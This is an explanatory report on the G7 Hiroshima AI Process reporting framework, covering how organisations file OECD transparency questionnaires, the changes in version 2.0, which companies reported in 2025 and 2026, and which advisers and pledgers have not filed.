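# Companies in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework

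## How a company becomes a participant

A company becomes a participant in the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework by filing a report, in which it answers a standard questionnaire about how it applies the HAIP's voluntary Code of Conduct. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the HAIP at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023 to develop common rules for advanced artificial intelligence, and the code is its main product for companies. Organisations have been able to file reports since February 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the framework and posts every report on a public web page, the register. Announcing that it will file, advising on the questions or joining a supporters' group does not put a company on the register.

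### From the Hiroshima summit to the launch

The leaders asked their ministers in May 2023 to hold talks on generative AI before the end of the year, covering subjects such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two results of those talks, a set of guiding principles and the Code of Conduct. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems, including foundation models (large models that can serve many different purposes). It contains 11 actions, in brief:

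1. Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what a system can do, where it fails and which uses suit it.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on AI governance and risk management.
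6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Control the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

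The code included no way to find out who followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento under Italy's presidency asked the OECD for one. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society organisation, quotes their request for "tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" in its timeline, *Hiroshima AI Process*. The request covered only organisations that commit to the code voluntarily.

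The OECD drafted questions with outside experts, including a task force of companies and research bodies, and then tested the questions in a pilot open to any organisation developing advanced AI (OECD, 2024). Twenty organisations from 10 countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the pilot's start date as 9 July, while the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) gives 19 July. The pilot ended on 6 September 2024.

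The OECD kept the pilot answers confidential to encourage candour, and published only a summary of the feedback. Participants liked the breadth of the questions and how closely they matched the code. But 14 of the 20 wanted repetitive questions merged, 13 wanted bullet points or hyperlinks, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples. Nine asked what key terms meant, including "advanced AI systems", the subject of the code. Four worried about having to disclose commercially sensitive information.

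The final version of the reporting framework went live on 7 February 2025. The OECD (2025) invited the first reports by 15 April and said it would accept later ones at any time.

### From eligibility to yearly update

A company that wants to report must first have its base in the right place. In its FAQ the OECD accepts organisations from a jurisdiction that meets at least one of three conditions:

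- it is a member country of the OECD;
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international partnership on AI policy;
- it adheres to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles that dates from 2019.

These tests are geographic. There is no minimum size or level of technical capability, although the G7 wrote the code for the most advanced systems. A consultancy with a few staff can therefore appear on the register beside a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, counted three organisations with fewer than ten employees among the 24 that had filed by late November 2025.

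Next, someone at the company opens an account. Under version 1.0, the OECD collected that person's name, job title and professional email address to authenticate the answers. Colleagues can work on a blank Word copy of the questionnaire, but the company has to submit through the online form. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates the time needed at three to four hours, depending on how easily the company can gather the information and coordinate internally.

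All first-round reports used version 1.0 of the form, which had 39 questions in seven sections. The examples below come from the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Section | Questions | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Testing whether a model is fit to leave development |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | Limiting access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
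| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | Sources of training data |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | Sharing information about incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content |
| 6. Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 4 | Research on social and environmental risks |
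| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | Digital literacy programmes |

Answering the 39 questions takes more work than their number suggests, because some cover several topics. The question on information security has five parts, ranging from cybersecurity policy to detecting insider threats, and the question on risk metrics also covers reporting channels and rewards for people who disclose flaws. Nearly all the answers are free text with no set length, and Bogen and colleagues found reports of between 9 and 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with detail on particular models, and one concentrated on its models. The company must answer every question, but "not applicable" is evidently accepted, since several of the published reports use it repeatedly. At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that the information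 is accurate and truthful at the time of submission.

The OECD then publishes the full report under the company's name. There is no confidential annex, so the company must remove trade secrets and personal data before submitting. Organisations that commit to the Code of Conduct and complete the questionnaire also appear under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's AI website, which displays their names, logos and reports.

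OECD texts differ on how binding the yearly update is. Under the FAQ, an organisation must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, and the OECD may remove it from the brand page if it does not. In the softer wording of the February 2025 announcement, reporting organisations were "welcome" to update each year, and in May 2026 the OECD (2026) "invited" them to do so. The removal rule applies to the brand page. The register keeps old reports, and on 30 November 2026 it still held reports from early 2025 by organisations that had filed nothing since. A company's presence on the register therefore shows that it has reported at least once, and the reporting period shows whether it has reported again.

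### What the OECD checks

According to the FAQ, OECD staff (the Secretariat) check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions, and that links and other supporting materials open, but they do not assess the substance of the submission. The OECD may ask for more supporting information that it will not publish, and for additional submissions between yearly reports.

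In the register's current disclaimer, the OECD says more bluntly that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of submissions before publication. The submitting organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its submission and for any confidential information it discloses.

Under both the FAQ and the disclaimer, nobody at the OECD tests whether a company does what it has written. The FAQ says staff look for unanswered questions and dead links, while the disclaimer mentions no checks of any kind. The two texts can be reconciled, since a company's location is not part of the "content" of its report and software can enforce complete answers. But the FAQ wording was still on the OECD's pages for the version 2.0 pilot in June 2026, and neither text establishes which one describes current practice. It is safer to assume that nobody at the OECD has read a report before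 it appears.

Under the FAQ, the OECD may later delist an organisation that turns out to be based in an ineligible jurisdiction, has not reported for over a year, or fails to answer a request for more information in time. It may also delist one that acted out of line with its report or knowingly gave inaccurate information. Delisting on that last ground is the only sanction for a false report, and because there is no routine check of a report's substance, it probably depends on a journalist, researcher or former employee exposing the falsehood.

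The OECD states in both its FAQ and its disclaimer that listing does not certify that a company complies with the Code of Conduct or endorse its practices or AI systems. The disclaimer adds that participation does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so a company cannot use its report as proof that it meets a national law, for example. Staying out breaks no rule and carries no penalty. The heaviest sanction in the rules is removal from a web page, which can apply only to an organisation that has already reported. A company's absence from the register is not, on its own, evidence that it manages risk badly.

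### What version 2.0 changed

On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced the questionnaire with a shorter one, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized firms and to attract more companies that build on other people's models (OECD, 2026). Such companies could already take part, and Bogen and colleagues found that six of the 24 early reporters wrote mainly as deployers, organisations that use or sell AI systems built on models made by others. But the earlier form's questions about training data and model weights often did not apply to them.

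The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections and has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. A company first ticks one or more roles. A model developer designs and trains models, an application developer builds products that contain them, and a deployer, in this form's narrower sense, uses those products. All three fill in the same questionnaire, but symbols on each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The OECD recommends 22 of the 31 questions for deployers, and the question on sources of training data only for model developers.

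Most questions now start with tick-boxes, followed by text fields. In version 1.0, companies described their testing methods in their own words. Version 2.0 has a list to choose from, which includes internal red teaming (simulated attacks by the company's own staff to find weaknesses), red teaming by independent outsiders, and public benchmarks. Several options suit small firms. A company can tick that its model or infrastructure provider handles cybersecurity tasks under contract, and one without formal thresholds for severe risk can describe how it makes decisions instead. New questions about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy, cover the limits a company places on what its agents may do, and the possible answers include "not currently implemented".

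Tick-boxes should make reports easier to compare. Bogen and colleagues saw the difficulty of comparing reports as the main weakness of the free-text format. But tick-boxes also make it easier for companies to disclose little. A tick beside "independent third-party red teaming" does not show who did the testing, how often, or what they found. The OECD does not verify the ticks, just as it did not verify the free-text answers. How informative the new reports are will depend largely on the text fields, many of which are still compulsory.

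Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has tried to make joining easier with a handbook for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The handbook goes through the questions one by one and draws on answers from earlier reports.

### The Partners' Community

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) also has a Partners' Community, whose membership list is easy to mistake for the register. In May 2024 Japan launched the HAIP Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. The Partners' Community followed in February 2025 for companies, international organisations and others that want to help those governments. One of its aims is to bring more organisations into the reporting framework, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

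The two lists are easily confused because they overlap. Of the 16 founding members, 12 were companies that had pledged a report three weeks earlier. The other four were the World Bank, Japan's development agency, the non-profit SaferAI and the OECD. The community had grown to 38 organisations by March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Members' commitments are voluntary and fairly light. They include seminars, workshops and sharing information on websites, according to the ministry's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*.

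A company can file a report without joining the Partners' Community, and members need not file one. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes Adobe and Palo Alto Networks in its October 2025 membership list, but neither had a report on the register at the end of November 2026. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS has a report from April 2025 but is not on that list. When a company announces that it has "joined" the Hiroshima AI Process, it may mean that it became a member or that it filed a report, and only the register shows whether it has reported.

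## Who has reported

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. The organisations include frontier developers, telecommunications operators, a preparatory school and several firms with fewer than ten employees.

### The first round

Twenty organisations from seven countries filed reports between February and May 2025. Seven were from Japan, six from the United States, two each from Canada and Germany, and one each from Israel, Romania and South Korea. The dates below come from the register, and the page counts come from an appendix by Bogen and colleagues. A micro-enterprise is a firm with fewer than ten employees.

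| Organisation | Country | Date (2025) | Type | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGOIT | Romania | 15 February | Micro-enterprise | 22 |
| West Lake (division of Palo Alto Research) | United States | 17 March | Research and education service, micro-enterprise | 13 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 20 March | Language model developer | 12 |
| Data Privacy and AI | Germany | 5 April | Micro-enterprise | 9 |
| Fayston Preparatory School | South Korea | 5 April | School | 14 |
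| NTT | Japan | 11 April | Telecommunications | 12 |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | 11 April | AI developer | 13 |
| TELUS | Canada | 11 April | Telecommunications | 23 |
| KYP.ai | Germany | 14 April | Business software | 27 |
| Anthropic | United States | 15 April | Frontier developer | 10 |
| Microsoft | United States | 15 April | Software and cloud services | 60 |
| NEC | Japan | 15 April | IT and electronics | 18 |
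| OpenAI | United States | 15 April | Frontier developer | 30 |
| Salesforce | United States | 15 April | Business software | 34 |
| SoftBank | Japan | 16 April | Telecommunications | 15 |
| Google | United States | 18 April | Frontier developer | 28 |
| KDDI | Japan | 18 April | Telecommunications | 17 |
| Fujitsu | Japan | 22 April | IT services | 17 |
| Rakuten | Japan | 23 April | Online retail and services | 14 |
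| TELUS Digital | Canada | 28 May | Digital services | 43 |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were clearly frontier developers, although Microsoft, which has special rules for its "highly capable" models, could count as a fourth. Four telecommunications operators also reported. One reason for the mixture is that the OECD's definition of advanced AI systems fits almost any AI system. According to Bogen and colleagues, it covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

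Some of the dates in the register are probably the days organisations submitted their reports. The register dates the report of Data Privacy and AI to 5 April, but an earlier copy of the same report (2025) is dated 22 April. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also dates the first public release of reports to 22 April. MGOIT was therefore first to file, but its report probably became public about two months later.

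### Late 2025 and the competing totals

Five more organisations reported before the end of the year. Milestone, a Danish video software company, submitted an 18-page report on 15 October. Amazon submitted 23 pages on 31 October, six months after the other large American technology companies. Two Japanese companies reported in November, the industrial group Hitachi (18 pages) and the AI company ABEJA (10 pages). The Indian IT services company Infosys was last, on 29 December. Any eligible organisation can file without an invitation, though Infosys attributes its participation to one that recognised its record in AI governance.

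These late arrivals explain most of the different totals in circulation:

- **19:** the reports that the OECD announced in April 2025.
- **20:** those 19 and TELUS Digital, which reported in late May.
- **24:** those 20 and Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA, the group that Bogen and colleagues studied.
- **25:** all the reports from 2025, including the one from Infosys.

The remaining discrepancies come from careless counting. The OECD's April announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, lists 20 names for 19 organisations because Rakuten appears twice. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* refers to "19 companies", but one of them is the school. CAIDP's list of the first wave has 17 names and omits MGOIT and West Lake. The University of Tokyo's (2026) English account of a November 2025 event gives 20 organisations in seven countries,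 while the Japanese version gives 24 in eight, which was the current figure.

In November 2026, the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* described 25 reports from 2025 as the basis of an earlier OECD analysis. But that analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations. It came out in September 2025, before the last five had reported.

### Length and style

The median report in the first round was 17 pages long. An organisation's size is a poor guide to the length of its report. MGOIT, a micro-enterprise, filed 22 pages, more than twice as many as Anthropic, and KYP.ai filed 27, nearly as many as Google's 28. Nationality is a better guide, as all nine Japanese reports from 2025 have 10 to 18 pages, while Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Salesforce and Microsoft each filed 23 to 60. These counts include the text of the questions, which makes up much of the shortest reports.

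Organisations also disagreed about what they were supposed to describe. Some told the OECD that they did not know whether to write about the whole organisation or about particular systems, or whether to answer as a developer or a deployer. Nearly all of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read covered company-wide practices, with or without detail on particular models. Their viewpoints were more evenly split:

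| Viewpoint | Reports |
|---|---|
| Mainly developer | 8 |
| Mainly deployer | 6 |
| Mixed or other | 10 |

About a third of the organisations linked heavily to outside material, and about a third referred readers back to their own earlier answers. A reader who wants one company's answer on, say, data quality may have to assemble it from several places.

### Four answers to the same question

The first question in the questionnaire is how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic (2025), Microsoft (2025), NTT (2025) and Data Privacy and AI each answered this question differently in their reports. Every report is titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*.

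| Organisation | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | One sentence that refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its online Transparency Hub |
| Microsoft | A long answer with three high-risk model capabilities and three categories of use |
| NTT | Two sentences on a group-wide checklist and three levels of risk: unacceptable (prohibited), high and limited |
| Data Privacy and AI | A series of tests from the EU's AI Act: whether a practice is forbidden, whether the system is high-risk, and whether it poses systemic risk |

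Microsoft starts with several paragraphs on its general commitment to transparency, one of which appears twice. It then names three capabilities it tracks in its most capable models: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and the ability to carry out expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft may release a model with low or medium risk in these areas if it has appropriate safeguards. A model with high or critical risk needs further review and stronger protections before release. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it commits to pausing development and deployment.

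The answer also covers how people use AI systems. Microsoft places specific restrictions on "restricted uses". "Sensitive uses", which could significantly affect matters such as a person's safety or rights, require notice to its Office of Responsible AI. "Unsupported uses" are foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

"High risk" has different meanings in the reports from Microsoft, NTT, and Data Privacy and AI. For Microsoft, it can be a rating of what a model is able to do. For NTT, it is a level that an internal policy assigns to uses of AI, and NTT says it based its definitions on the EU AI Act and Japan's guidelines for business. For Data Privacy and AI, it is a legal status under Article 6 of the Act. Counting the companies that have a "high-risk" category would therefore reveal very little about whether they treat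 the same systems with the same caution.

Anthropic's answer refers readers to its hub, so it cannot be compared with others using the register alone. Anthropic answered most of the questionnaire this way. It answered a few questions directly, writing that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing severe risks from its models) when they join, and describing how it reminds users that they are talking to an AI. Referring readers to the hub saves repetition, and the hub may well contain more detail than a questionnaire would. But Anthropic can change the hub at any time, so its report is a weak record of what the company said about its practices in April 2025.

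Salesforce (2025) answered the first question differently, by describing a procedure. Specialists in responsible AI review each product with the team that builds it, sort possible harms into types, and estimate the risk before and after safeguards. Salesforce also listed what it forbids customers to do with its generative AI tools, such as developing weapons or making automated decisions with legal effects.

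Short answers can still be informative. In a report of only 12 pages, NTT makes several plain admissions that an outsider could check a year later. The company does not publish information about its training data. It has no reward programme for people who find vulnerabilities in its large consumer services, and it was still planning help desks to take reports of malfunctions in some systems.

Longer reports contain more evidence, though it can be hard to judge. Microsoft says it uses one AI model to play a hostile user against the system under test and another to assess the resulting conversations. Its staff compare the second model's judgements with those of people and adjust its instructions accordingly. Salesforce reports 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises by September 2024, and a fall in biased outputs from 69% to 4% in content generated with one partner. It does not say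 in its report how it measured bias or how many outputs it tested, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret.

### What the OECD found in the first 20 reports

The OECD looked for patterns across these very different documents in its September 2025 analysis. A summary, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, attributes the clearest differences to what companies make and whom they sell it to. Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models set capability thresholds (levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply), such as Microsoft's tracked capabilities.

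Companies with consumer products often publish model or system cards, which describe a system's abilities, limits and test results. Companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. NTT, for instance, gives customers test results for systems that retrieve documents to help a language model answer. The public may therefore learn less about an AI system used by a bank or hospital than about a popular chatbot, even when both suppliers have filed reports.

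The OECD found that most organisations tell users about AI through their policies and product design, but that few have adopted technical markers such as watermarks. Microsoft attaches "Content Credentials", a record of a file's origin, to all images from its Bing Image Creator. NTT offered only text generation at the time and left labelling to its service agreements, saying that labels in the text might affect the user's experience.

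The reports don't fully support some of the OECD's conclusions. Its summary describes investment in AI safety as "growing", but this was the first round, so there are no earlier reports to compare, and the evidence consists of companies' own accounts. The summary also uses phrases such as "many organisations" and "a small number", so it is unclear how common a practice was among the 20 that reported.

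### The 2026 reports

The OECD had published 35 reports from 2026 by the end of November. Sixteen came from organisations that had reported in 2025 and 19 from newcomers. Nine of the 25 organisations from 2025 had not reported again. The 16 include an American entry with no name in the register's text, which is very probably Google's because Google's 2025 entry also lacks a name there.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Newcomers in 2026 |
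|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** | **19** |

France went from no reports to more than any other country. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire came out in May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, and official promotion there is a likely reason for the increase. Japan still leads over the two years combined, with 11 organisations to France's 10.

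Most of the French newcomers use AI in a particular industry. They include the freelance marketplace Malt, the legal research company Jus Mundi, the clinical research company Excelya and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. Criteo, an advertising technology company with French origins, is listed under Luxembourg. The Canadian newcomers include the large language model developer Cohere, the software company OpenText and the health technology company League. Cohere is the only newcomer widely known for building general-purpose models. The growth in 2026 therefore came mostly from companies that apply AI, the group the OECD had hoped to attract with the shorter form.

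Thirty-one of the 35 reports have the same publication date, 2 October 2026, but the OECD says that organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. The other four date from November and all come from newcomers: Odysai in France, Cognisant in Japan, SUHUL in the United States and By My Side Labs in South Korea. More reports may follow soon. In May the OECD asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but in November it set a cut-off of 15 January 2027 for a forthcoming analysis.

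Tick-boxes have made answers in the new reports easier to count. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the first 31 organisations to report in 2026 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific practices for identifying risks from agents. Only eight described assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, as well as the model. One micro-enterprise told the OECD that it examines what each AI tool "could do without human action". The OECD rarely gave such figures for the first round of reports.

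## Who stayed out, came late or has not returned

A company's absence from the register means little by itself, since almost every company is absent. It is informative if the company was eligible to file and had either helped design the framework or promised a report. The OECD has published the names of its advisers and of the companies that pledged to report, so anyone can check them against the register.

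The comparisons below use the register as of 30 November 2026. They may miss a few reports that the OECD had received but not yet published, since reports submitted in the summer of 2026 did not appear online until October.

### The pledges of February 2025

Thirteen companies had promised a report when the framework opened on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. Twelve of them had filed by 23 April. Seven met the OECD's target date of 15 April, and SoftBank, Google, KDDI, Fujitsu and Rakuten were late.

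Amazon filed on 31 October, more than six months after the target date, though this broke no rule. It almost certainly knew about the framework, because its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, had advised on the questions.

All 13 companies that pledged to file therefore did so within the year. Filing did not require a pledge, and eight of the 20 first-round reports came from organisations that had not made one, including TELUS and AI21 Labs. Meta and Mistral AI advised on the questionnaire but neither pledged nor filed.

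### Advisers with no report

The task force had 17 members, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The table counts Google DeepMind with its parent company, Google, and AWS with Amazon.

| Reports by 30 November 2026 | Task force members |
|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI |
| 2025 only | AWS |
| 2026 only | OpenText |
| None (companies) | Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI |
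| None (other bodies) | German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), SaferAI |

Nine of the 17 have now reported. Bogen and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that fewer than half had done so, and OpenText's first report has since raised the share above half.

DFKI is a research centre, LNE is a French national testing laboratory and SaferAI is a non-profit. The rules allow such bodies to file, but these three do not sell AI systems, so their absence is weak evidence of how the AI industry sees the framework. SaferAI remains active in the wider process. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists it among the organisations that will share information on AI governance under the Friends Group's 2026 action plan.

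The absence of the five companies is harder to dismiss. Meta and Mistral AI both train general-purpose models. Databricks sells data and AI software, iGenius is an Italian AI company, and Leonardo is an Italian aerospace and defence group. All five are eligible because they come from OECD member countries. They also advised on the questions, so they knew them and had a chance to influence them, though advising did not commit them to answer.

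Members of the Partners' Community, the supporters' group, have been more likely to file reports than companies with a seat on the task force were. Bogen and colleagues found that most of the developers and deployers in the community had filed a report. This is partly because most of its founders had just pledged to submit one.

With iGenius and Leonardo missing, the register has no Italian organisation, although the OECD developed the questionnaire under Italy's G7 presidency. The United Kingdom is the only other G7 country without an entry. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google's reports are listed under the United States.

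### The pledges of May 2026

When the OECD launched version 2.0, it published a much longer list of organisations that had committed to using the new form. The list has 55 names and one blank cell. The blank falls where Google would come in alphabetical order, so the total is very probably 56.

By the end of November, 21 of the 56 had a 2026 report on the register and 35 did not. Leaving out Google would make it 20 of 55. The organisations that had reported before were much more likely to file:

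| Pledgers in May 2026 | Filed in 2026 | Not yet filed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had reported in 2025 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Had never reported | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | **21** | **35** | **56** |

The five organisations that reported earlier but have not returned are Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA and KYP.ai. Mistral AI is the best-known model developer among the 30 that have never reported. The 30 also include the IT services groups Capgemini and Sopra Steria, the French research organisation CEA, the online fashion retailer Zalando and Safran.AI, part of the aerospace group Safran. Many of the others are small French firms. Lack of staff might explain why some of the small firms are absent, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of Capgemini or Amazon.

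Only 38% of the 2026 pledgers had filed after six months, which looks much weaker than the 2025 record, when 12 of 13 companies had filed within 11 weeks. But the two lists differ. The 2025 list consisted mostly of large technology and telecommunications companies, many of which had followed the process for a year or more. The 2026 list came out at a launch event in Paris during France's G7 presidency and included dozens of organisations new to the framework.

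It is also too early to call the 35 pledges broken. The OECD set no deadline for them, and a report filed by 15 January 2027 will still be in time for the OECD's next analysis.

Fourteen of the 35 reports from 2026 came from organisations that were not on the May list, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi. Meta was not on the list either, so it could still report, though no report from it had appeared by the end of November.

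### First-round reporters that have not returned

Fourteen of the 20 first-round organisations filed again in 2026. The six that did not are SoftBank, Preferred Networks, AI21 Labs, KYP.ai, West Lake and TELUS Digital.

| First-round group | Reported in 2025 | Reported again in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American companies that had pledged | 5 | 5 |
| Japanese companies that had pledged | 7 | 5 |
| Organisations that had not pledged | 8 | 4 |
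| **Total** | **20** | **14** |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three clear frontier developers in the first round, all returned. Small organisations did not consistently drop out. Two of the three micro-enterprises, MGOIT and Data Privacy and AI, filed again, while SoftBank, one of Japan's largest companies, did not.

Three of the six, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and KYP.ai, pledged in May 2026 to file under version 2.0. The other three, AI21 Labs, West Lake and TELUS Digital, made no such pledge, though TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, did file again. TELUS Digital had marked several sections of its 2025 report "not applicable" because, as Bogen and colleagues note, it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

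Milestone, Amazon and ABEJA, three of the five organisations that joined in late 2025, have not returned either. Their first reports turned a year old only in October and November 2026, so they have had less time to return. Including the late arrivals, the return rate is 64%.

All nine missing organisations had passed the OECD's 12-month limit for the brand page by the end of November. The 14 first-round organisations that returned had also passed it before they filed again, since they first filed between February and April 2025 and the OECD received no 2026 reports before June. They were probably waiting for the new questionnaire, which the OECD was already piloting in March. A gap of more than a year has therefore been normal so far and is weak evidence that an organisation has left for good.

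### Developers on none of the lists

xAI, Apple, Nvidia and IBM did not advise on the questionnaire, appear on either pledge list or file a report. As American companies, they are all eligible. IBM does belong to the Partners' Community, according to CAIDP, but none of the four has broken a promise by staying away. xAI leaves the largest gap in what the register covers, because it develops frontier models.

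The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and uses Hiroshima reporting as one of 37 indicators. Three of the nine are on the register: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (assessed as Google DeepMind). Meta, xAI and Mistral AI could file but have not. The other three, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are Chinese.

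The OECD's eligibility rules appear to exclude Chinese developers. China is not an OECD member, and when the framework opened in 2025 it neither belonged to the Global Partnership on AI nor adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Unless that has changed, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai could not file from China. The OECD's rules do not specify whether a subsidiary in an eligible country could file for its Chinese parent.

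Bogen and colleagues found that the rules excluded organisations from 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process as members of the Friends Group, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam. Organisations from three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, might be eligible because the European Union itself adheres to the Recommendation. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to all Friends Group members, which would still leave out Chinese companies because China is not in the group.

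### Explanations from the absent companies

Meta, Mistral AI, xAI and Amazon have very different histories with the framework:

| Company | Advised on the questions | Pledge, February 2025 | Report in 2025 | Pledge, May 2026 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, through AWS | Yes | 31 October | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No | No |
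| xAI | No | No | No | No | No |

The main accounts of the framework contain no explanation from any of the four. The OECD's lists and announcements give names and dates but no reasons. Bogen and colleagues deliberately approached organisations that had advised on the framework or knew of it but had not filed. Bogen and colleagues describe the obstacles in general terms and do not say why any particular company was absent.

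The other large set of interviews does not fill the gap, because it covered only companies that had reported. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants in April and May 2025, before Amazon had filed. SoftBank and Preferred Networks took part, but a year before they could have filed a second report. The other eight organisations did not give interviews, in some cases because they did not reply. They included AI21 Labs, KYP.ai and West Lake, so there is no account from these three of why they joined or why they have not returned.

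All four companies are eligible, so ineligibility does not explain their absence. Nor does unfamiliarity explain it for Amazon, Meta and Mistral AI, which had inside knowledge of the questionnaire. Meta is also willing to answer some outside questions about safety, since it answered the Future of Life Institute's company survey for the 2026 index. Z.ai answered that survey too, so at least one Chinese developer is willing to answer a foreign organisation's questions about its safety practices. xAI, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer it.

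Meta and xAI are absent from the register, but both have published safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will handle severe risks from its models. Mistral AI had not published a full framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in early June 2026, days after the company pledged to submit a report. Its report, if submitted, could therefore add more to the public record than one from Meta or xAI would.

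## The reasons companies gave

Companies that filed reports said they wanted to win the trust of customers and governments, influence future rules and organize their AI governance. The evidence is best for large companies, especially Japanese ones. The explanations for not filing are not tied to particular companies.

### The Tokyo interviews

Ema and colleagues interviewed each of their 11 companies online for 30 to 45 minutes. They usually spoke to the one or two people who had drafted the company's report, but in a few cases only to the person in charge at a Japanese branch. Some companies shared a session, and some interviews ran out of time before the last question.

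The interviewees spoke for themselves, not their employers. The researchers named the companies but did not attribute answers to them. Anonymity probably made people more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from matching a motive to a company or telling how many companies shared it.

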